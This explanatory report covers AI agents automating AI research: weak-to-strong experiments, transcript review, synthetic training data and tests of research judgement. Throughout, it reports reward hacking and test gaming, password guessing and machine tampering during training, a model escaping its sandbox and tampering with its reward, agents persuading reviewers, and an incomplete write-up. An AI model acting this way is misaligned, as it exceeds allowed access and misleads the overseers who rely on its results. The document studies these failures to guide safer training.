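By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 no longer included these automated tests, because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. METR, which assessed the model before its release, found it especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous score and plenty of feedback. The model did worse than experts on two evaluations that required more judgement, one of them an open-ended research task with a written report. METR suspects that feedback in much of real AI research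 is sparser and takes more resources to obtain than in such tests.

### Agents on a safety problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had to come up with their own methods for training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision and study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

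The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A method that brings the strong model to 70 percent recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best one recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97 percent. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

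The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because at eight hours a day the two people would have worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of what the agents used. But extra hours alone wouldn't have been enough, since the agents went well beyond tuning the published methods. One method they invented recovered 75 percent of the gap by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model grouped similar texts.

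People still helped keep the search broad by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as weighting some training examples more than others. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. More detailed guidance made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents could no longer test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

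The agents also found ways to raise the score that were unrelated to the research question. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. In an extreme case described by Wen and colleagues, an agent tried many random seeds, picked the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Agents also changed single answers and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. No one on the team had predicted these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

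Results on new data give a better idea of how much of the 97 percent was real, and they show that at least one of the discoveries was not specific to a single dataset. The best method from the original task, which was about judging chat answers, recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding results worse.

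The test closest to actual model development went less well. The team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers tried only this one method and suspect they adapted it poorly. But gains found at small scale often vanish in larger models, and the agents had fitted their methods to the models and data they worked with.

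In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude search for training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had experimented on. Claude Sonnet 5 also worked directly on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its usual safety training. Within 60 hours and just over 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

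That is much better evidence of practical value than the Sonnet 4 trial, because the agent was working on a frontier-scale model. But Anthropic had not tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and public benchmarks cover only some of the behaviour that matters. There were also still attempts to cheat, which a monitoring model found in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

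### The apple-picking model

In all of these cases agents found improvements that people had missed, but they may not be able to keep finding them indefinitely. Cunningham and Shetty compare the search for improvements to picking apples with a robot that is cheaper than a human picker but can't reach as high. The robot soon clears the lower branches, and after that more robot hours achieve very little.

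In the simplest version of the model, λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, while people can reach all of them. The amounts spent on people and agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds the apples it can reach. The share of apples still on the tree is then

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

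Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that people alone would find 63 percent of everything with their first $1 million, which corresponds to a rate r_H of 1 per million. The first $180,000 spent on agents then finds 33 percent of all improvements. Another $180,000 spent on agents adds less than 6 percent, whereas the same money spent on people would add 11 percent. A company should therefore start with agents and switch to people when a further dollar buys the same progress from either, which happens at

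x_A = (1/r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)),

or about $179,000 in this example.

In the apple-picking model, a new generation of agents causes a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the rate that people can sustain, and running the same agent twice doesn't double the jump. Many other models of AI-assisted research instead assume that AI multiplies researchers' output, so better AI makes progress permanently faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, the jump was equal to between a week and a month of professional work on a given optimisation problem.

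They find support in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 77 successive records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Only four records, all recent, list help from AI systems. Two of those four reduced the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent with standard techniques, such as replacing slow loops with faster library functions. Muon, an optimiser that people developed during the contest, had earlier reduced it by 21 percent. Developers have since used Muon to train some very large models.

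This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, which joined after people had already found many of the big gains. Small gains also added up in the speedrun. The average record cut the time by less than 5 percent, but together the records cut it from 45 minutes to 1.4, which would take about fifteen improvements of Muon's size. Some of the largest cuts came from techniques that people imported from other projects, and an agent that knew the literature well might also have tried them.

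Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about the whole field. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appear only every few years. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. If he is right, many of the possible improvements are easy to find, and agents that never have a brilliant idea can still do a large part of the work. But a major new idea can also make many small improvements possible, since every new optimiser has constants to tune. Cunningham and Shetty leave this effect out of their equation, although they acknowledge that human discoveries give agents more to improve.

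The agents' reach can also grow. A better model can find improvements that its predecessor couldn't, and these may help to build a still better one. When the apple-picking model includes this feedback, agents can keep the process going without people only if there are enough improvements just beyond their current reach, and nobody has measured how many there are.

Newer models seem to do better. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a version of the speedrun with a limited budget and found it markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. Success on this test still falls somewhat short of inventing a training method as useful as Muon. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find more easy improvements in prompts and the software around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply, than in pre-training,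 where it takes an expensive run to learn whether a change works at scale.

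## Analysing, filtering and producing training data

The search loop improves the code that trains a model, but a model's abilities also depend on the text and tasks it learns from. Developers now use models to inspect this material and to write a growing part of it. If the sparse-attention model does well on short texts but badly on long contracts, the attention window may be too narrow, the training documents may contain too few passages that depend on something 50,000 tokens earlier, or some test contracts may lack the page with the answer. The researcher can only tell these causes apart by looking at the data and the model's attempts, and there is far too much of both for her to read.

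### The cost of reading a million transcripts

A transcript records everything an agent wrote during a task, every command it ran and every result that came back. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The model calls used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need five and three quarter hours to read one attempt. The costs in the table are based on token prices from September 2025, a 500-token report on each transcript, and a wage of $50 an hour for the person.

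| Reader | One transcript | One million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.2 cents | $11,700 |
| GPT-5 | 15 cents | $149,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $1.76 | $1.76 million |
| A person | $288 | $288 million, or about 2,900 years of work |

The figure of 115,000 tokens is probably too high, because an agent often resends the earlier part of its transcript with each new call. If only a tenth of the text is new, every cost falls to roughly a tenth. Even then, GPT-5 would be about 2,000 times cheaper than the person, who would need almost 300 years.

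After a model has read the transcripts, someone still has to decide what to do about its reports. If agents cheat in 1 percent of a million attempts, and the reviewing model catches 90 percent of these but also flags 2 percent of the honest attempts, it flags 28,800 attempts, of which 9,000 involve cheating. Reading all the flagged transcripts in full would take a person 83 years. Kapoor and colleagues checked only a sample of their flagged transcripts by hand.

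They had models review 1,634 transcripts with Docent, a tool introduced in Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. The user describes a behaviour in words, and Docent finds the transcripts that show it. In about 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent ran into a fault in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The agent might have failed anyway, but a researcher who saw only the scores would have blamed the model for all of these failures. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. One ready-made agent had real test questions among its built-in examples, so the team threw out its results, which they had already paid for.

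*Hodoscope*, which presents a tool for human review, reports that model reviewers are surprisingly easy to persuade. When an agent cheats and gives a sophisticated reason for it, the reviewer often accepts the reason. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that they dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. For *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled transcripts, METR combined human labelling, keyword searches and checks of suspicious scores, and found 103 cases in which models had bypassed or ignored a task's constraints without being prompted to.

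### From a login screen to a removed task

Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5.1 partly by reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. A small fraction of these tasks opened on a login screen, and the instructions contained no password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123" and, in extreme cases, for creating a new access key for itself. Automated classifiers looked for cheating, but they often couldn't tell whether an action was legitimate because a full desktop offers so many unusual ways of doing things. Staff found the problem fairly early in the run by reading attempts themselves.

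Anthropic then tested whether the model had learned a trick for a few tasks or a general habit, using login screens on simulated machines that had not shown this fault in training. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to obtain or guess login details in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the machine in more serious ways in about 20 percent of attempts. Since the older models guessed too, either tasks of this kind had been in use for some time or models tend to guess passwords anyway.

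An environment is a task together with the simulated machine and the program that scores the result. Anthropic next audited every environment in the computer-use set and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it easy. It removed those from future runs until it could improve them, and added new environments that discourage cheating. These changes came too late for Mythos 5.1, which cheated in around 15 percent of attempts at unfamiliar computer tasks.

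The company had tested new environments for loopholes before using them, but with older models that couldn't find these ones. It had also never retested old environments after improving the test. Anthropic has since found that a weaker model discovers many more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions. This matters because the model that will train on an environment is usually more capable than any model available to test it.

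### Filtering and rewriting text

Pre-training data raises the same problem on a larger scale. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes labels for educational value, subject and safety on more than 30 trillion tokens. Having GPT-5 read 30 trillion tokens would cost $37.5 million at its 2025 price. To avoid this cost, developers often have a large model grade a sample, then train a small, cheap model to imitate the grades.

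In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had an open model with 70 billion parameters rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. They kept pages with a predicted rating of at least 3, about 8 percent of the text. A model trained on these pages scored 57 percent on ARC, a test of school science, compared with 46 percent for a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Because the rating model was told to judge usefulness for teaching at school level, the filter probably also removed good fiction, ordinary conversation and advanced research, a loss that a school science test would not measure.

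Filtering leaves less text to train on, and repeating the same text brings diminishing gains. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, therefore had a model rewrite pages in different styles and from different angles, and checked that each rewritten passage kept the original meaning. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares repetition with rewriting on an early version of the Kimi K2 model. After ten passes through the original text, the model correctly answered 23.8 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. After one pass through each of ten rewritten versions, it correctly answered 28.9 percent. The training text presented the facts about equally often in both cases, so the gain probably came from the varied wording, unless the rewriting model added facts of its own.

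### Keeping the answers that pass

On verifiable tasks, a model that usually fails can still produce a solution nobody has written down if it tries repeatedly, which rewriting existing text can't do.

A developer might start with 10,000 mathematics problems and a model that solves each with a probability of 20 percent. The developer samples 16 solutions per problem, 160,000 in total, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. About 32,000 solutions pass. The chance that a given problem gets at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97 percent, so about 9,700 problems now have a worked solution. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the solutions that passed, which makes the successful approaches more probable and the others less so. The new information comes from the check, which separates the 32,000 good solutions from 128,000 bad ones that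 were just as plausible to the model.

The 97 percent figure depends on all the problems being equally hard. If the model solves half of them 40 percent of the time and the other half never, its average is still 20 percent and it produces 32,000 correct solutions, but they cover only 5,000 problems. More sampling won't help with the rest, for which the developer needs easier intermediate problems, hints or a stronger model.

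An imperfect check causes a different difficulty. If it passes every correct solution but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, 6,400 wrong solutions enter the training set, where they make up one sixth of the examples. With success rate p and a share f of wrong solutions that pass, the share of wrong examples is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Model's success rate | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Share of training set that is wrong |
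|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80,000 | 4,000 | 5% |
| 20% | 32,000 | 6,400 | 17% |
| 2% | 3,200 | 7,840 | 71% |

The same check is adequate for easy problems but useless for very hard ones, the ones for which developers most want examples. A second check that also passes 5 percent of wrong solutions, but fails independently of the first, would cut the 6,400 wrong solutions to 320. But checks rarely fail independently. Two sets of tests written by the same model may both omit the case of an empty input file, and then the second set catches nothing that the first missed.

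In mathematics, faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer, and a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. In programming, *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) lists leaked solutions, ambiguous task descriptions and tests too weak to catch incorrect changes. These faults have inflated benchmark scores, and in training data they would let the same wrong solutions through. Cleaning large collections by hand costs too much, so researchers increasingly have several models vote on whether a fix is valid.

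DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used this method for its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sampled many solutions from a partly trained version of the model, kept the correct ones and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the company added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects.

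Reinforcement learning applies the same check to a model repeatedly, so the model can learn to exploit a gap in it. *Steering RL Training* tested this deliberately by letting a small Qwen model either solve coding problems or overwrite the function meant to test its solutions. The model learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and then did so 79 percent of the time in evaluation. The skill also carries over to new cases. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples that exploited faulty tests, then tested them on 13 new kinds of fault. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35 percent. When not asked, GPT-OSS still cheated in about a quarter of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent, so a bad example may teach a model how to cheat without making it much inclined to do so.

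### Written principles as a grader

A contract summary has no single correct answer for a program to check against. Developers have used language models to produce and grade training data for such tasks for several years. In 2022, *Self-Instruct* used GPT-3 to expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 instructions, and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used a model to criticise, revise and compare answers according to a short list of written principles. Developers now often give the grader a more detailed scoring guide, called a rubric. A rubric for a contract summary might award two points for the right notice period, two for the termination fee and one for pointing out where the contract is unclear.

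A summary that calls every clause unclear would always earn the last point. During training, Claude Mythos Preview similarly earned a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. In February 2026 Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments.

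Moonshot's graders had the opposite bias. Its rubrics for Kimi K2 penalised hedging and self-justification, partly to stop the model from using them to raise its score, and Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain. A rubric has to specify how much caution is right in each case, because a general rule for or against caveats gives the model an easy style to imitate.

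A faulty reward can mislead a model that was never trained on it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned classic reinforcement learning puzzles into text and gave each a score the model could see and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Models that had never trained on the puzzles got high visible scores and did worse on the hidden ones. A developer can test a grader the same way, by holding back a second, more expensive measure and checking whether the two scores diverge.

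### Building tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses up tasks quickly, because a task is only useful while the model sometimes fails it. In a common version, the training program samples several attempts at a task and compares each score with the group's average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per task, this happens in 17 percent of groups when the success rate is 20 percent, and in 85 percent when it is 2 percent. As the model improves, tasks that were useful become too easy, and someone has to supply harder ones.

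DeepSeek automated this work for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An agent fills a small database, for instance with hotels, restaurants and attractions in various cities, and writes tools for querying it. It proposes a task with a solution and a program that checks solutions, and revises them until the solution passes. It then makes the task gradually harder, adding tools when the existing ones aren't enough. Planning a trip under a dozen constraints can take a model many attempts, but a short program can check whether a plan stays within its budget and never uses the same hotel twice. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks, but not tasks that the model solved by cheating.

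By spring 2026, Anthropic was making training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to decide on each one that the automated review flagged. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems that ranged from broken tasks to rewards for cheating, and allowed them back into use only after they were repaired.

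Successful cheating has become rare, by Anthropic's own measurements. In a large family of coding environments, earlier Claude models earned a reward by cheating in 0.12 to 0.44 percent of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 in about 0.06 percent. Another Claude model counted the cheats, so the figures omit any it didn't recognise. Attempts to cheat were far more common, at roughly 20 to 28 percent in the environments that recent models shared.

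To see what its quality control prevents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated test machine, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything comparable. No company would deliberately use a training set made up entirely of faulty environments, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how much harm a few percent of faulty tasks would do.

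Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders don't know the details of Anthropic's training system, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* rebuilt the experiment outside the company and found some of the same effect.

### Learning from a larger model

A developer with a strong model can skip most of this work for a smaller model by training it on the strong model's output, a method called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on its 800,000 examples. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead solved 47 percent.

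Alibaba's Qwen3 report compares reinforcement learning with distillation, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the AIME 2024 score from 55 to 67.6 percent, while distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised it to 74.4 percent. In this version of distillation, the small model writes its own solutions, and a larger model gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. A 5,000-token solution therefore provides 5,000 corrections, whereas a reward at the end only shows whether the whole solution was right. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Once that model exists, distillation can transfer its abilities with relatively little compute, but so far this has helped small models more than frontier models.

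Training on a model's output can also pass on traits that the developer never meant to copy. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12 percent of answers before this training and in more than 60 percent afterwards. Harmful traits spread the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had learned to give malicious answers, the copy gave such answers to harmless questions about 10 percent of the time, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on numbers from a normal model did so less than 1 percent of the time.

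The effect nearly disappears when the two models have different origins. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but had no reliable effect on a Qwen model. This suggests that the trait isn't passed on through any meaning in the numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a simple version of the explanation. Suppose a teacher is one small training step away from a starting model, and a student with the same starting point takes one small step towards imitating the teacher on any text. Then the student's step can't point away from the teacher's (the dot product of the two changes is never negative). Imitating the teacher on numbers moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and those parameters also determine which animals it prefers.

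These experiments therefore suggest that a new model trained from scratch should inherit little from its predecessor in this way. The risk is greater within the post-training of a single model, where one checkpoint often writes the examples for the next. If the checkpoint that solves the 10,000 mathematics problems has picked up a habit of cheating elsewhere, its correct solutions might pass the habit on, and the answer check would not detect it. Reading the examples wouldn't help either, since in the number experiments neither the researchers nor a model asked to look for the trait could reliably find it in the data. Developers therefore have to test the checkpoint that writes the data as well as the data.

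### Loss of variety

When models learn from other models' text over several generations, rare material disappears first. If one document in 1,000 deals with medieval bell towers, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none mentions a bell tower is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the subject to learn from, and no later generation can bring it back.

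Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) observed this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each generation's training set, the models got only slightly worse.

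In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept all earlier data, real and generated, and added each generation's output to it. Their language models no longer deteriorated. Linear regression, a simple case, shows why. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error again, so after n generations the error is n times the original. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total in generation i and contributes at most 1/i² of the original error. The total error therefore never exceeds the original multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if the data are replaced and at most 1.55 times if they accumulate, even though only a tenth of the accumulated data is real.

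The dramatic results thus depend on discarding the real data and filtering nothing, and no company has a reason to do either. A milder loss of variety is harder to avoid. Keeping only correct solutions favours the approach that already succeeds most often. If a model solves a problem by algebra in 18 percent of attempts and by geometry in 2 percent, 90 percent of the kept solutions use algebra. After training on them, the model will try geometry even less often, though it may need geometry for the next problem. Developers can limit how many similar solutions they keep per problem, but they then discard some correct work.

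### The remaining need for human data

Pre-training works best on a mixture of generated and ordinary text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Web text rephrased by a model, which still requires human-written originals, was no better by itself than ordinary web text. But when there was a lot of training data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. Textbook-style text written by a model did notably worse by itself. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily write better training text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also notes that purely generated data often does worse than mixtures that keep some human text.

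Post-training now needs much less human writing. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the safety of Opus 4.8, the best solution used just over 2,000 training examples built from simple templates or public data sets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure, though the result was somewhat less safe. For tasks whose solutions can be verified, a check can replace most human-written solutions, and the people who used to write them can write problems and checks instead.

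Material from experts remains valuable where work is hard to check. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and start-ups turn complex existing software into training tasks. These methods draw on skill that people already have. To exceed that skill, a model has to produce examples better than any expert's, either by working longer on each one or by learning from tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought expects this to be possible but harder than copying experts. *本周AI项目推荐* (黄, 2026), a Chinese overview of start-ups that sell training data, cites an estimate by Handshake that several leading AI companies now spend close to $1 billion a year on human data. Handshake sells such data and benefits from a high estimate, but companies would be unlikely to pay experts anything like this much if their own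 models could already write the same material.

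## Interpreting results and choosing the next experiment

Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is the skill of choosing questions, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to stop. Agents now do much of the work surrounding these decisions. Their judgement is harder to measure, because a wrong interpretation usually looks as sensible as the right one until someone runs another experiment.

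### One score with several explanations

Suppose the small sparse-attention model has finished training, and its loss is almost as low as the standard model's. The researcher tests both on 200 long texts, each with a question about a fact 50,000 tokens before the end. The standard model answers 82 percent of the questions correctly and the sparse model 45 percent.

A score of 45 percent is suspiciously high, even though it looks like a loss of accuracy one might accept for a model that needs much less compute. The model's 24 layers process the text one after another, and in each layer a token can draw on the previous 1,000. Information can therefore travel about 24,000 tokens in total, so a fact 50,000 tokens back can't reach the answer. The researcher has to find out how the model got 90 questions right about facts it should have had no access to. She can think of four explanations, and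 each is easy to test.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses the answers from general knowledge | Ask the questions without the texts | 12 percent correct |
| The fact appears again nearer the end | Search the texts for the answer | It does in 60 of the 200 |
| The test program shortens long texts, which moves the fact closer | Compare the lengths before and after | No text is shorter |
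| One layer still uses standard attention | Change a token 50,000 places back and see whether the output changes | It changes |

After the second test, guesses and repeated facts explain only part of the score. The model answers correctly on 48 of the 60 texts with a repeated fact and on 42 of the other 140, or 30 percent. If it gets 12 percent of those 140 right by guessing, 18 percentage points remain unexplained, and with 140 questions chance rarely moves a score by more than 8. The last test shows that the rest comes from a bug. The agent that wrote the code overlooked one of the places that compute attention, so one layer still compares every token with every earlier one. The tests from the coding stage could not have caught this, because both kinds of attention give the same output on a text of 900 tokens, and the overlooked layer doesn't give any token access to later ones.

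The repair takes a minute, and then she has to choose the next experiment. She would learn little from training the model again with the window in all 24 layers, as planned, because she already knows that such a model can't find anything 50,000 tokens back. Following up on the bug is more interesting, because a single standard layer evidently carries some information over the whole distance. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one standard layer and 23 windowed ones need 7.3 billion comparisons, about a sixteenth of the 120 billion that 24 standard layers need. She could train versions with one, two and four standard layers to see how quickly the score approaches 82 percent. Several published models mix the two kinds of layer.

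If those versions disappoint her, she has to decide whether to give up. How far a failure should lower her hopes depends on how good the test was. Let p be the chance she gave the idea beforehand and d the chance that the experiment would have detected a working idea. If a useless idea never passes, the chance that the idea works despite the failure is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose an idea has a 50 percent chance of working. If it fails in a strong experiment that detects 80 percent of working ideas, that chance falls to 17 percent. A quick test on a tiny data set might detect only 20 percent of working ideas, and a failure there lowers the chance only to 44 percent, so someone who gives up after the quick test has learned very little about the idea.

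### Why training helps less here

Reinforcement learning improves coding because a program can score each attempt within seconds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Both problems arise in choosing a new research direction.

One reason is the computing time needed to check each attempt. If a test takes a minute, checking eight attempts at each of 1,000 coding tasks takes about 133 hours of CPU time. If a developer can only judge a proposed experiment by running it, and each run takes 100 GPU-hours, the same number of attempts takes 800,000 GPU-hours.

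The score is also unreliable because good decisions often end in failure. Suppose a better choice of experiment raises the chance of a useful result from 10 to 15 percent. That would be a large advantage over a career, but a developer would need about 350 tries of each choice to distinguish the difference from chance. In ordinary research, nobody runs the rejected experiment, so the records contain only the chosen experiment's outcome.

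Experts could score the decisions instead, but they disagree with each other. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second review would have rejected about half of those accepted. A model trained on such verdicts would learn partly from noise, and might also learn how to make a paper look acceptable.

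Getting feedback from past work whose outcome is known takes fewer resources. A company has records of thousands of research sessions, and a model that can see how a session ended can judge what somebody should have done halfway through. Anthropic has used this idea to test its models. A developer could in principle also use it for training, but the model being trained could exploit the judge, as it could any other grader.

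### The next step in a research session

Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing or a model that scored poorly on a benchmark. At each moment, the researcher began a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's actual choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, proposed a better step 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

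The 64 percent figure covers only moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the company's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview and a researcher chooses well at four moments out of five, the model would beat her at 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 20 ≈ 29 percent of all moments. It would reach 50 percent only if she chose badly about two thirds of the time.

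A model can still be useful to a researcher as a second opinion if it is right when she is wrong. But she doesn't know at the time that she is wrong, and when her own plan is good, most of the alternatives the model offers are no improvement, so she would need good judgement to know when to take its advice.

The judge might have preferred proposals from its own family of models, but it favoured the person in most of the second set of moments, so any such preference can't be overwhelming. Hindsight is a bigger worry, because a judge told that the crash came from a faulty chip may reward a proposal that happened to mention chips over one that made more sense on the evidence available. The rise from 51 to 64 percent amounts to about 17 of the 129 moments, a little more than twice the standard error if the two results are independent, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.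 No one carried out the proposals, so the study measures only single suggestions, whereas an investigation may need a hundred decisions, each of which depends on how the earlier ones turned out.

### Whole research projects

Two other tests from 2026 gave agents a complete project on a question that people had recently answered.

Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method as a starting point and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably,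 and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions that had no single score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, one on personas and one on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a conference. The agent had done all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers without hesitation, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

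A shortage of ideas doesn't explain these failures. In the Kirgis experiment, the agents proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they rejected their own hypotheses after testing them on small synthetic or hand-assembled data sets. By the arithmetic above, such a test is weak evidence of whether an idea works. The agents nevertheless presented the negative results as substantial findings, and within ten hours they had dropped their most ambitious goals for good.

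In Epoch AI's later runs, two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they did not have to invent the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method works. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reimplementation, which its write-up did not mention. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These models had the right idea but either failed to carry it out or did not recognise that their implementation was at fault.

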